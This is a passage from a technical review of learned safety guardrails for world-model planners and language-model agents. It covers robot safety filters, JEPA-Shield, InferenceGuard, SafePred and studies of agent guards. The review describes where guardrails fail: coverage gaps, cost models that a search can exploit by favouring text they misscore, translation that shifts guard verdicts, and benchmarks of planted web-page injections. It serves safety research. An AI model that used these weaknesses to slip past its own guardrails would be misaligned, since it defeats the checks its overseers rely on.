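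The benefit also depends on the policy that the filter supervises. With a policy trained to imitate safe demonstrations, the arm failed in 44% of attempts without a filter, 51% with the plain filter and 15% with the uncertainty-aware filter. The plain filter's confidence in unfamiliar actions may have caused more failures than the filter prevented. The arm left 28% of attempts unfinished with the uncertainty-aware filter, compared with 4% without a filter.

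Seo and colleagues also used a real robot arm to play Jenga, the game of pulling blocks from a tower. They replayed 50 recorded sequences of actions that had made the tower collapse. The failure rate was 82% with the plain filter and 8% with the uncertainty-aware one. The tower always had the same arrangement as in training, apart from small shifts in the blocks.

### Why the predicted state is not enough

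The imagined car that jumps to safety ends up in an ordinary place, so a detector also needs the action as an input to flag that the recorded data has no example of that action in that situation.

The researchers compared the two kinds of detector on the car, using recordings that never entered the hazard. A filter based only on the familiarity of latent states passed about 44% of unsafe states as safe. The figure was 13% when the filter used pairs of states and actions, and 5% with the ensemble. An appendix describes the 44% as false alarms, but loosening the ensemble's threshold raises the same measure to 57%, as it would for missed hazards. The result agrees with the weak novelty scores that Tian and colleagues found for planners. It also applies to a guardrail cost, which in LeCun's design takes the predicted state as input but not the action that led there.

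### A test of shared ignorance

Seo and colleagues trained the world model, the failure classifier and the ensemble on the same labelled recordings, so where the world model lacked data, the classifier did too. The experiments therefore test whether a system can detect when its components lack the same training data. They do not test a case where the world model has learned about a hazard from unlabelled video but its guardrail has not.

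In a further experiment that makes this clearer, they trained the car's filter on 1,000 careful drives plus a varying number of random ones, some of which entered the hazard. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe states.

| Random drives added | Plain filter | Uncertainty-aware filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 79% | 93% |
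| 50 | 84% | 93% |
| 100 | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 97% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 97% |

The uncertainty score u helps only when data are scarce. But every added drive came with labels, so the world model and the classifier improved together. Training the world model and the ensemble on all the drives, while withholding from the classifier those that entered one particular hazard, would have created a coverage gap. Because the ensemble's training data would have included that hazard, u would probably have stayed low there. A score for uncertainty about the cost might have detected the classifier's error.

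An ensemble's uncertainty score can stay low when all its networks make the same error. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on 1,500 drives and then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's networks had all learned the normal speed, so they made the same wrong prediction. The uncertainty score stayed low throughout the zone, and the car hit an obstacle.

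Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each predicted latent state with the state the encoder produces once the next image arrives. It then considers every latent state within some radius of the next prediction and uses the lowest safety value among them. The radius is large enough to cover a chosen share of past errors, and the filter adjusts that share as it goes:

α_new = α_old + λ × (α_target − miss)

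where miss is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 if it did not. With a target of 10% and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers α from 10% to 5.5%, so the next radius has to cover 94.5% of past errors instead of 90%. A hit raises α to 10.5%, and the radius can shrink a little. In the slippery zone the errors grew, the radius widened and the filter steered the car away in time.

Like the round-trip check, this method can't reveal a coverage gap, because it works only when the world model makes a visible mistake before the harm occurs.

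### Hazards missing from the latent state

A filter also fails if the encoder does not capture the hazard. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a real robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax rose above 72 °C, which is hard to judge from a colour image. A filter trained on colour images alone failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. A filter that also received images from a thermal camera lifted it every time.

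Both filters had correct labels, because the researchers derived them from the thermal camera. More labels of the same kind would not have enabled the colour-only filter to determine how hot the wax was. Training the world model to reproduce the thermal image from the colour image did help. After that training, the arm lifted the pan in all 20 trials without a thermal camera at run time, though at less consistent temperatures. The model apparently learned to predict what lifting achieves, but not to identify exactly when to lift.

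In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) steered a simulated ball through a maze containing one block. The block was visible to the camera but missing from the world model's latent state. To test this, they made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. They compared three ways of using the safety labels.

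| Where the labels enter | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A classifier on the planner's latent state | 1.8% | 15.3% | 0% | 30.2% |
| The world model's own training | 2.1% | 11.6% | 10% | 31.8% |
| A separate encoder, trained only on the labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 86% | 16.1% |

The researchers had used conformal calibration to set each filter's threshold so that it would accept about 2% of hazards, and all three filters met that target within statistical error. But the target is an average over all hazards, including wall collisions, which a filter can predict from the ball's position. A calibrated guardrail can therefore meet the target even when most of its misses fall in one category. The classifier on the planner's latent state accepted block hazards at more than seven times the target rate.

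Calibration also makes a filter with poor information overcautious. If a dangerous scene and a safe one have the same latent state, the filter can't refuse an action in the first without refusing it in the second. Mootz and colleagues measured this by sorting similar latent states and actions into cells and calculating the percentage of safe actions that fell in a cell with a hazard. It was 96% to 97% for the planner's latent state and 44% to 46% for the separate encoder's. A planner reached 39% of reachable goals with a filter that used the planner's latent state and 72% with one that used the separate encoder's, the same as with no filter. Contacts with the block fell from 11% of episodes without a filter to 1% with the separate encoder.

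The separate encoder gives the guardrail information that the world model lacks, which is the opposite of a coverage gap. But the guardrail works from the current image and judges only the next action, a burst of five pushes. It can't score the later states of an imagined plan, because the world model doesn't predict the separate encoder's latent states. The calibration is also limited to hazards from random actions, and Mootz and colleagues leave the extension to a planner's own proposals for future work. These two sources of actions correspond to the labelled distribution p and the planner's distribution q in the coverage bound.

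### JEPA-Shield

A hand-written rule needs the right physical quantities as input. In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) built a planner that decodes such quantities from a latent world model. It has to park a car, or a tractor with a trailer, using overhead images. The vehicle must not hit anything, leave the permitted area or jackknife (fold the trailer too far towards the tractor).

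The team trained a LeWorldModel, froze it and added two networks. A motion predictor converts imagined states into positions and headings relative to where the vehicle is now. A decoder uses the encoder's features for the current image to estimate the probability that each pixel belongs to an unsafe area. Pixels at 50% or more count as unsafe. Its training penalised missed unsafe pixels more heavily than false alarms. Collisions can then be checked geometrically using the outputs of both networks.

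The predicted motion may be wrong, so the team surrounded each predicted path with a tube of possible positions and headings. They set its width by conformal calibration on 1,000 held-out recordings. Each recording contributed its largest prediction error, after the team had divided errors by a typical scale for that coordinate and time step. Writing q for the 951st smallest of these 1,000 scores and σ for the scale,

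tube = predicted value ± q × σ

Suppose the planner predicts that the car will pass 50 cm from a parked van, with σ = 40 cm and q = 0.5. The tube extends 20 cm to either side, so the rule has to hold even if the gap is only 30 cm. Uncertainty about the angle between a tractor and its trailer widens the area that the trailer might occupy, even on a nearly straight path.

A component called the shield then checks each plan one action at a time. At each action, it tests whether the vehicle could follow the plan up to that point and then stop, with the whole tube clear of unsafe areas. It keeps the longest part of the plan that passes and replaces the rest with braking, so the rules act as hard constraints. The planner applies the shield to every candidate during the search. It applies the shield again to the final plan because that plan is an average of candidates, and averaging a path to the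 left of a van with one to the right may produce a path straight into the van.

The team ran 96 parking tasks in each of three settings. The table gives the share of tasks that ended in successful parking.

| Version | Car | Tractor and trailer | Car, photorealistic images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |
| Shield without the tube | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
| No shield | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% |
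| Learned clearance score as a penalty | 29.2% | 35.4% | 57.3% |

The full system had no observed violations in 288 episodes. If the episodes are independent, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 1%. Without the tube, some violations occurred in the two simpler settings.

The last row is the closest to a learned guardrail cost in a weighted sum. A network estimated the vehicle's clearance from obstacles along each imagined path, and the planner added a large penalty if the estimate was negative. Violations occurred in 36.5%, 41.7% and 12.5% of episodes in the three settings. Without the shield, the planner still decoded motion and geometry, but 34.4% of its tractor-trailer episodes were unsafe, so the comparison doesn't show that decoding physical quantities made the difference by itself. Most of the safety improvement on that task came from enforcing the rules strictly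 and having a way to stop.

### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The team proves that a returned plan satisfies the physical constraints with at least 95% probability, assuming, among other things, that the vehicle starts with a valid stopping plan and the obstacles stay still. The guarantee holds only at the boundaries between blocks of actions, which are 0.2 seconds apart, and only if the vehicle carries out the plan without replanning. In the tests, however, the vehicle replanned after every block.

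The calibration recordings and the chosen plan must also be exchangeable, meaning they behave like draws from the same source in random order. The recordings contain actions by experts and existing controllers, whereas the planner picks its plan from thousands of candidates by predicted cost. This can favour plans with unusually large prediction errors, as Tian and colleagues found on the Wall task. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold for all candidates at once and that the selected plan must meet the exchangeability assumption.

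For the coverage question, the proof's most important assumption is that the constraint check for unsafe areas is never more lenient than the physical constraint. The team leaves it to other work to ensure this. The tube covers errors in the predicted motion but not errors in the decoded map, so if the decoder marks a low wall as clear ground, the shield will check the path against the wrong map.

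### A learned distance with a hand-set margin

Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, published in the same month, has much less reassuring results. In two simulated tasks, a small robot had to reach a series of goals without entering hazard zones, and in the harder task it also had to avoid touching vases. A network called a barrier estimates the distance from the robot to the nearest hazard, using the latent state. A person sets a safety margin ε, and h is the estimated distance minus ε. At every step of the plan, the planner requires

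h(next state) ≥ 0.95 × h(current state)

With a margin of 20 cm and a hazard 50 cm away, h is 30 cm, and the next step may reduce it to no lower than 28.5 cm. The closer the robot gets to a hazard, the smaller the steps it can take toward it.

Younger wanted the constraint to direct the search instead of rejecting candidates afterwards. The planner starts from a plan found by random sampling and approximates the world model and the barrier with linear functions near that plan. It solves this simpler problem exactly, moves to the solution and repeats. Each simplified problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also that problem's best solution overall.

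In the main comparison, 21% of episodes ended in a violation with this planner and 25% with each of two sampling planners given the same computing time. The difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when Younger pooled all six world models trained for that planning horizon.

Between 93% and 98% of the violations came soon after a plan that the barrier had already marked as breaking the limit, so the barrier was not the main cause. A violation followed on about 1 step in 2,000 after a plan that met the limit, compared with 1 in 30 after a plan that did not. The planner had no fallback, so when it found no acceptable plan, it carried out an unacceptable one. JEPA-Shield brakes in that situation, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies, though their tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

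The learned distance was accurate partly because its labels were easy to obtain. Every recorded observation included readings from a simulated lidar, a sensor that measures distances, and Younger computed the labels from these. The barrier therefore had a label for every step used to train the world model, roughly 0.9 million in one task and 1.15 million in the other. This is close to matched coverage, and it is possible because a sensor can measure distance.

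A larger margin did not always help. In the easier task, raising ε from 0 to 50 cm reduced violations from 57% of episodes to 7%, but the robot achieved much less. In the more crowded task, violations fell from 37% to 13% with margins of 10 or 20 cm and then rose to 43% at 50 cm. Younger found that at that margin the planner more often failed to find any plan that met the limit.

### From the rule to the decoder

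JEPA-Shield's rules apply only to objects that its decoder detects. The decoder learned what counts as unsafe from maps that a simulator supplied for about 12,000 to 13,000 episodes in each setting. If the training images included only cars, a coverage gap in the decoder could cause it to mark a bicycle lying in a parking space as clear ground, even if the world model predicted the vehicle's path to the centimetre.

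Learning to estimate distance is easier than learning to classify failures, because the training data can come from harmless scenes. A robot can collect thousands of images of hotplates at various distances without scorching anything, and a lidar or a thermal camera can label them automatically, as in the studies by Younger and by Kim and colleagues. The network's errors are in centimetres or degrees, so engineers can check them against an instrument and add a margin. The images still have to include enough kinds of hotplate.

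The limits in JEPA-Shield and in Younger's study are all limits on position. For other physical hazards, such as excessive heat or force, engineers can set a limit on a sensor reading. Many failures, though, have no such quantity to limit in advance. People can recognise a toppled tower or a spill, but whether a push will topple the tower depends on friction, weight and how the blocks lean. Seo and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on labelled outcomes.

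Kim and colleagues did the same for a robot that tilted an opaque bottle, which was either empty or full of rice. With a colour camera alone, the model assigned a low spill probability to more than half of the actions that caused a spill. They used conformal calibration to hold the spill rate near 12%, and full bottles then spilled in 14% of trials. But the robot became so cautious that it completed the pouring motion with only 18% of the empty bottles. Adding a touch sensor to its finger raised that to 60% with the same spill rate. The touch sensor helped even though nobody could write the hazard as a limit on its readings.

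The social terms in LeCun's proposal are harder still, because no instrument measures whether somebody nearby is in pain or frightened. A robot can also cause distress while keeping a safe distance. A guardrail for such harms would probably have to learn from human ratings, as Byrnes suggested.

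## Tests of software agents whose guardrails use predicted outcomes

Software agents can also do harm that no instrument measures. An email may disclose confidential information, or deleting a log may make a later audit impossible. A guardrail against such harms has to predict an action's outcome and then judge it. Several teams now use a language model for both steps.

In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a guardrail of this kind for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Before the agent acts, a language model predicts what will change on the screen and how the action will affect the rest of the task. It compares this prediction with a written list of safety policies and identifies any that the action would violate. The violations determine a risk score, and if the score is too high, the agent receives an explanation and has to propose another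 action. People write the policies, but a trained model interprets them, so this guardrail cost is partly hand-written and partly learned.

With GPT-4o as the agent, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which the agent complied with the policies from 87% to 99% on OS-Harm, a test of computer use. On WASP, which plants malicious instructions in web pages, the share rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. A language model judged compliance. The agent also completed more tasks on both tests, though average latency roughly tripled. These results don't show how much of the gain came from accurate forecasts, because the agent also received safety advice and revised plans.

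### Advice and vetoes

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared an agent without a predictor to two ways of using forecasts in an agent's decisions, both modelled on existing systems. In the first, forecasts are advice that the agent can ask for and may ignore. In the second, the guardrail has a veto. It checks every eligible action before the agent carries it out and blocks those it rates as too risky.

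The tests used two benchmarks. HarnessAudit consists of digital workflows, such as filing a compliance report. Its safety score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the agent keeps to limits on tools, data and the flow of information, and its completion score gives partial credit. IS-Bench consists of simulated household tasks. An attempt counts as a safe success if the agent completes the task and passes the safety checks. In each case, the same model acted as both agent and predictor.

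| Agent | Guardrail | Workflow safety | Workflow completion | Household safe success | Household task success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 76.8 | 83.6 | 23.0% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Advice | 73.4 | 84.4 | 24.2% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Veto | 85.1 | 82.4 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | None | 69.5 | 88.1 | 20.4% | 96.2% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | Advice | 70.1 | 88.2 | 20.0% | 96.8% |
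| Gemini-3.7-Flash | Veto | 72.2 | 88.2 | 33.0% | 92.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | None | 64.4 | 85.7 | 28.3% | 98.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Advice | 62.5 | 84.2 | 28.9% | 96.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Veto | 74.5 | 77.3 | 21.2% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | None | 72.5 | 89.8 | 27.5% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | Advice | 75.1 | 83.3 | 22.0% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | Veto | 78.3 | 85.2 | 26.0% | 94.0% |

On the workflows, the veto raised the safety scores of all four models by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but three of them completed less. Advice lowered the safety scores of two models. In the household tasks, the veto clearly helped only Gemini.

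Some of these differences may be noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never used the option to get a forecast in the household tasks, yet its safe success was 5.5 points lower than without the option. Three baseline scores for Qwen on the workflows, all without a predictor, ranged from 76.8 to 78.8. There is therefore good evidence that a veto doesn't always help, but only weak evidence that it can make an agent less safe, mainly GLM's fall of 7 points in the household tasks.

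Advice may have done little because the agents seldom asked for it. They asked in 25% to 47% of workflow tasks and at most 16% of household tasks. In the workflows, they usually changed their next action after asking, but the recorded rate of unsafe-to-safe corrections was at most 20%.

The veto also multiplied the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, by 6.3 on the workflows and 3.2 on the household tasks. Each blocked action requires a new proposal and another forecast.

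### Predicting several actions ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts separately, without letting them influence an agent. They gave seven models the beginning of a recorded run and the next proposed action, and asked whether that action or a specific later one would be risky. The latest action they asked about was the sixth in the workflows and the third in the household tasks, counting the proposed action as the first.

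Overall accuracy was a poor guide to how well a model caught risky actions. If 10 actions in 100 are risky and a model flags three of them and nothing else, its accuracy is 93%, but its recall, the share of risky actions it flags, is only 30%. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly. For several models, recall dropped sharply after the first action while accuracy stayed fairly stable. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to predict how an agent's environment responds, kept comparatively steady recall when it judged the later action directly.

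The test is harder than a planner's task in one respect, because the models had to predict what the agent would do after the proposed action as well as the consequences. A planner's later actions are already in the plan it is scoring, so the drop in recall may overstate how quickly its forecasts would get worse.

Attackers can also manipulate the outcomes that a guardrail predicts, so forecasts that are reliable in ordinary use may not be reliable under attack.

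### Wrong forecasts or wrong judgments?

The recall test scores only the risk verdict and the list of violated policies, so its results don't show whether an error came from a wrong forecast or from misjudging a correct one.

The models judged the same recorded runs with the full rules for the task, with rules extracted from other examples or, in the household tasks, with only general safety guidance. They were particularly likely to have high accuracy but weak recall in the household tasks when they lacked the full rules. Because the runs were the same each time, some of these misses were probably specification errors.

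Zhao and colleagues also replaced forecasts with real outcomes. They ran each proposed workflow action in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the environment), checked the result against the safety rules, and gave that assessment to the guardrail.

| Agent | Safety with forecasts | Safety with sandbox | Completion with forecasts | Completion with sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 | 84.7 | 82.4 | 78.3 |
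| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.5 | 73.8 | 77.3 | 78.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 72.2 | 82.4 | 88.2 | 89.7 |

The sandbox helped only Gemini, though it should have helped all three agents if wrong forecasts of the next step had caused most violations. Even Gemini's gain may not have come from better forecasts, because the sandbox replaced the model's judgment as well as its forecast. The sandbox also tested one action at a time, so it could miss harm that built up over several. The design therefore doesn't show what share of the failures came from wrong forecasts rather than wrong judgments.

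Another experiment garbled or replaced the feedback. When Qwen received unrelated text instead of an explanation, its safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6 and its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains need not come from the content of the forecasts. But this change left the risk verdict in place, so the guardrail could still block dangerous actions, and the agent lost only the advice on how to fix them. When the researchers also reversed the verdict, completion fell to 13.7, and safety rose to 90.1 because the agent could do little that would break a rule.

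In one household case, the guardrail correctly identified a hazard but misjudged its risk. An agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the first attempt and recommended switching off the strip, but the simulator did not allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the model still identified the live strip as a hazard, but classed it as manageable and gave it a risk score of 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7. The guardrail therefore let the agent pour, and the attempt failed its safety check. This is an example of the coverage gap, but one case is not enough to tell how common the gap is.

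### A guard that is told the future

In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of error better. They trained one model to summarise where an agent's run is heading, then judge whether the run is safe given that summary. They then replaced the model's summary with one of what actually happened next. No real guard could have this information, but the comparison shows how much a guard could gain from better forecasts. The table gives attack success rates on three tests.

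| Version of the guard | AgentDojo | AgentLAB | LPS-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No forecasting | 9.2% | 14.3% | 21.1% |
| Its own forecast | 5.4% | 8.8% | 7.5% |
| The true future | 4.1% | 6.3% | 5.3% |

Forecasting helped a great deal, particularly on LPS-Bench, which tests long plans. But when the guard was given the true future instead of its own forecasts, the attack success rate was still 71% to 76% as high. So most of the remaining failures probably came from the guard's judgment rather than its forecasts, unless the summaries left out the harmful detail.

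Xiong and colleagues trained prediction and judgment on the same 75,180 labelled examples. Their results show that judgment can be weaker than prediction even when the two share their safety training. Like the robot experiments in which the world model and the classifier learned from the same recordings, the study does not test a predictor that has learned from far more data than its guardrail.

A judge can also fail because the forecast omits information the judge needs. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in a small latent world model that guards language-model agents. The model first learns from recorded runs to predict the next latent state. It then learns from labelled hazards to compute two risk scores from the predicted state, one for immediate danger and one for danger building up. This second stage also adjusts parts of the world model so that its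 latent states keep the evidence used to compute the scores.

DreamGuard is the closest of these software guardrails to LeCun's design because it applies learned costs to imagined latent states. In live tests it achieved a safety rate of 72.9% and preserved 90.4% of task utility, and each check took about 25 milliseconds. But Lin and colleagues set the thresholds using safe runs, as Seo and colleagues did for their robot filter, and this method limits only false alarms.

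### InferenceGuard

Researchers can use text generation to study the guardrail cost without prediction error. When a language model adds a word, the next state is the old text plus that word, so it is known exactly. If the cost then rates harmful text as harmless, the error is in the cost.

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, used this setting for a system called InferenceGuard. A learned cost model scores the text for harm as the language model writes it, and the system keeps track of a safety budget z that starts at 10. If the latest piece of text costs c, the new budget is

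z_new = (z − c) / γ

where γ is a discount factor of 0.999, close enough to 1 to ignore in an example. If three pieces cost 4, 3 and 5, the budget falls from 10 to 6, then 3, then −2. Once it reaches zero, the answer receives a prohibitive penalty, however helpful it is. The budget is thus a hard constraint of the kind that LeCun described in 2025.

The system searches for text that stays within the budget. In the main tests it drew 128 continuations of 32 tokens each, kept the best quarter and continued from those. If it found no safe continuation, it tried again and avoided the tokens that had failed. A critic used the language model's internal state and the remaining budget to estimate whether each unfinished answer would end within budget and how helpful it would be. The language model needed no retraining.

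Ji and colleagues tested this on Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which was trained for safety, using prompts from the safety research dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. The comparison below is with a similar search that adds a weighted safety cost to the task cost. For each model, it uses the better of two search sizes.

| Model | Method | Answers within budget | Seconds per answer |
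| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca-7B | No guardrail | 29.5% | 1.1 |
| Alpaca-7B | Weighted sum | 52.4% | 60 |
| Alpaca-7B | InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 71 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | No guardrail | 75.9% | 1.2 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | Weighted sum | 87.4% | 64 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | InferenceGuard with critic | 100% | 39 |

The large difference between the weighted sum and InferenceGuard suggests that a hard constraint keeps a system within a learned limit much more reliably than a weighted sum does. But both kinds of search took far longer than ordinary generation.

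### What the proof guarantees

Ji and colleagues also prove that the ideal version of their method is safe "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. Their proof assigns an infinite cost to every answer that exceeds the budget. Any way of generating text that had a nonzero probability of producing such an answer would then have an infinite average cost. So if the best way of generating text has a finite average cost, its probability of exceeding the budget is zero.

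The theorem assumes that some method of generating text has a finite average cost, and it describes the best possible method. The actual system tries only a limited number of continuations, so Alpaca still exceeded the budget on 9% of prompts.

More importantly for the coverage question, "safe" in the theorem means within budget according to the learned cost. Let c be the learned cost of each piece of text and h its true harm, measured on the same scale. Leaving out the discount, the theorem guarantees that

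c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T ≤ 10

The same limit applies to the true harm if c is at least as large as h for every piece. But if the cost model gives a harmful paragraph a cost of zero, the budget doesn't change, and the system can produce the paragraph without violating the theorem. JEPA-Shield's proof depends on a similar assumption, and neither proof shows that its assumption is true.

The experiments have the same limitation, because Ji and colleagues used one cost model to train the critic, steer the search and score the results. The 100% result for Beaver therefore means that this cost model scored no answer as over budget. That result can't reveal text that the cost model scores incorrectly, and a search through many candidates for low-cost text may favour such text.

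### Changing the language of the request

A direct test of mismatched generalization would use a language or code that the language model writes well but the cost model interprets poorly. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work. No published test from 2026 appears to vary the language, encoding or format while a separate cost scores predicted outcomes. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* and *Lumen-bench* (2026) vary the language for models that use tools, but they test the models' own safety behaviour.

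In the closest experiment, a separate guard judges a proposed action without forecasting its outcome. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, took 1,220 labelled steps from recorded agent runs and translated the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, leaving the action, the history and the correct label unchanged. To measure ordinary noise, they also made trivial changes to the spacing of the English request.

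Among nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translation changed 1.5% of verdicts in French and 4.4% in Amharic, after subtracting the noise. It affected four guards built specifically to judge agents the most, changing an average of about 6% of their verdicts in Swahili and Amharic. Translation increased both kinds of error. Nemotron Nano 9B caught 54% of unsafe steps in English and 7.4 percentage points fewer in Amharic, while a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family blocked 5 points more of the harmless steps. For one request about Paris hotels, TS-Guard blocked 12% of steps before translation into Turkish and 92% after.

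The strongest guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdicts in all five languages. It also gave the same verdicts when Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the request, so it could judge these steps from the rest of the record, and its consistency across languages does not show that it understood the translations.

Because the proposed action never changed, these shifts are failures of judgment. They would probably be larger if the harmful material itself were in an unfamiliar language, since the experiment left the tool calls and their results unchanged from the original benchmark. It also didn't test encodings such as Base64, on which GPT-4 and Claude had shown the clearest mismatch in 2023.

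## Experiments that widen what a cost covers or make it cautious about unfamiliar states

Better forecasts don't help when a guardrail cost assigns the wrong value to an outcome that the world model predicted correctly. The cost needs labels for the kinds of outcome that the planner considers. A world model can supply pictures of those outcomes, so people can label a scorched towel as dangerous without a robot having to scorch one.

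*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method in which a world model generates imagined trajectories and a user labels each step good, unsafe or neutral. Several networks learn to predict the labels, and the system uses them to search for new trajectories to ask about. The loop repeats until the user is satisfied with the predictions, and a planner starts acting on them in the real environment only after that. ReQueST learns a single reward that covers both the task and danger, but the same loop could train a separate guardrail cost.

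### Choosing which imagined outcomes to label

Labelling random trajectories would waste most of the user's time on ordinary scenes, so ReQueST runs four different searches for useful ones.

| What the search looks for | Why |
| --- | --- |
| Most disagreement among the networks | To find states they can't yet score |
| Highest predicted reward | To expose bad plans that the networks score as good |
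| Lowest predicted reward | To add examples of danger, which are otherwise rare |
| Greatest distance from trajectories already labelled | To make the examples more varied |

The search for high predicted reward is the most relevant to the coverage gap because it targets the same plans a planner would choose. If the networks predict high reward for a drag across the hotplate, the search will tend to find it, and the user can correct the networks before a robot carries out the plan.

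Each search picks the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ × log p(τ)

where J(τ) measures what the search is looking for and p(τ) is the trajectory's probability according to the world model. A large λ keeps the trajectory realistic. If λ is zero, the trajectory can include states that the agent could never have reached from where it started.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map while avoiding a trap. It started far from the trap during training and close to it in the final test. ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe states without sending the agent to any of them, and the agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods, which got feedback only on states the agent visited during training, learned to recognise none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

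This success depended on setting λ to zero. Reddy and colleagues designed the task so that realistic trajectories from the training start should not be enough. It is easy to ask a person about arbitrary positions when a state is two coordinates, but an arbitrary image may make no sense to them. In a car-racing game with image observations, realistic trajectories worked best. The users in all these tests were programs that knew the true reward, so the tests did not include the mistakes a person might make in reading a scene.

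### Human labels in a 3D environment

About two years later, *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tried ReQueST with people. An agent with a first-person view had to collect apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors explored the arena for a total of 160 hours, and their recordings supplied about 10 million frames for training the world model.

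Labelling took another 10 hours. For each imagined clip, a contractor drew a curve rating how good or bad each moment was, with negative values close to the edge. The first 500 clips came from random actions. The researchers then trained a network on these curves, searched for 100 clips with high predicted reward and 100 with low, and had a contractor label those too. The two rounds produced about 25,000 labelled moments, or one for every 400 frames of recorded video.

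The process caused between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns about the edge by falling off it. Most of the remaining falls happened because the contractors made mistakes while exploring. The finished agent ate two of the three apples on average.

The reward network trained on images predicted by the world model, the same kind of input it would receive during planning. The second round of clips also came from a search, whereas the imagined states in Singh's retraining came from recorded actions. But the planner drew only 128 random action sequences and followed the best one for 50 steps before planning again. V-JEPA 2 uses 10 rounds of 800 candidates to choose a single action. A longer search might have found errors that this one missed.

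Rahtz and colleagues also removed every recording that contained a fall, retrained the world model and collected new labels. The agent was about as safe as before. Contractors could mark the edge as dangerous even though the world model's training data contained no falls, because the edge is visible before the agent reaches it. Labellers would have no such visual cue for a hotplate that looks the same hot or cold.

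### Outcomes people can't judge and hazards the queries miss

Rahtz and colleagues assume that a person can recognise when a trajectory contains an unsafe state or is heading towards one. This is reasonable when the danger is a cliff, but less so when a software agent deletes a log, because the predicted screen may show only a tidier folder. In the apple task, the clips lasted less than a second of play, and contractors took about 90 seconds to label each one. Labelling harm that develops over several minutes would require longer clips or a written summary.

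Labellers also need to see the states they label. The world models in the apple task and the racing game could produce images, but LeCun's design predicts latent states without turning them back into pixels. Engineers could add a decoder that draws a picture from each latent state, but the picture will not show a hazard that the latent state omits. In the maze that Mootz and colleagues studied, the latent state omitted the block, so a decoder would probably have drawn an empty corridor, and a careful labeller would have called it safe.

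A random sample of imagined clips can easily miss a rare hazard. Suppose 1 in 10,000 clips shows a towel on a hotplate. A sample of 500 then has about a 5% chance of including at least one. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 30,000 clips, which is 750 hours of labelling at 90 seconds each. For its Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic generated labelled examples automatically from a written list of harms. Doing the same here would save most of those hours, but a person would still need to include hotplate hazards in the list.

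Searching for high-reward clips can find a hazard like the hotplate much sooner if it lies on a shortcut. But shortcuts depend on the task and the starting point. If the robot's training tasks never make the hotplate route attractive, nothing steers the search toward it, and the gap may stay hidden until a change, such as moving the towel hook, makes that route a shortcut. Searching for clips on which the networks disagree doesn't reliably help either, because they may all have learned to treat only flames as dangerous and so agree that the hotplate is safe.

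The loop can't repair prediction errors. If the world model wrongly predicts that the towel will clear the hotplate, a labeller will correctly mark the imagined outcome as safe.

### Extending a goal cost outward

Some costs can be trained on the planner's own attempts instead of people's labels. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (November 2026) build on the observation that latent distance often works near a goal even when it fails further away. Their method uses the region where this distance is reliable to collect training data for the next region out.

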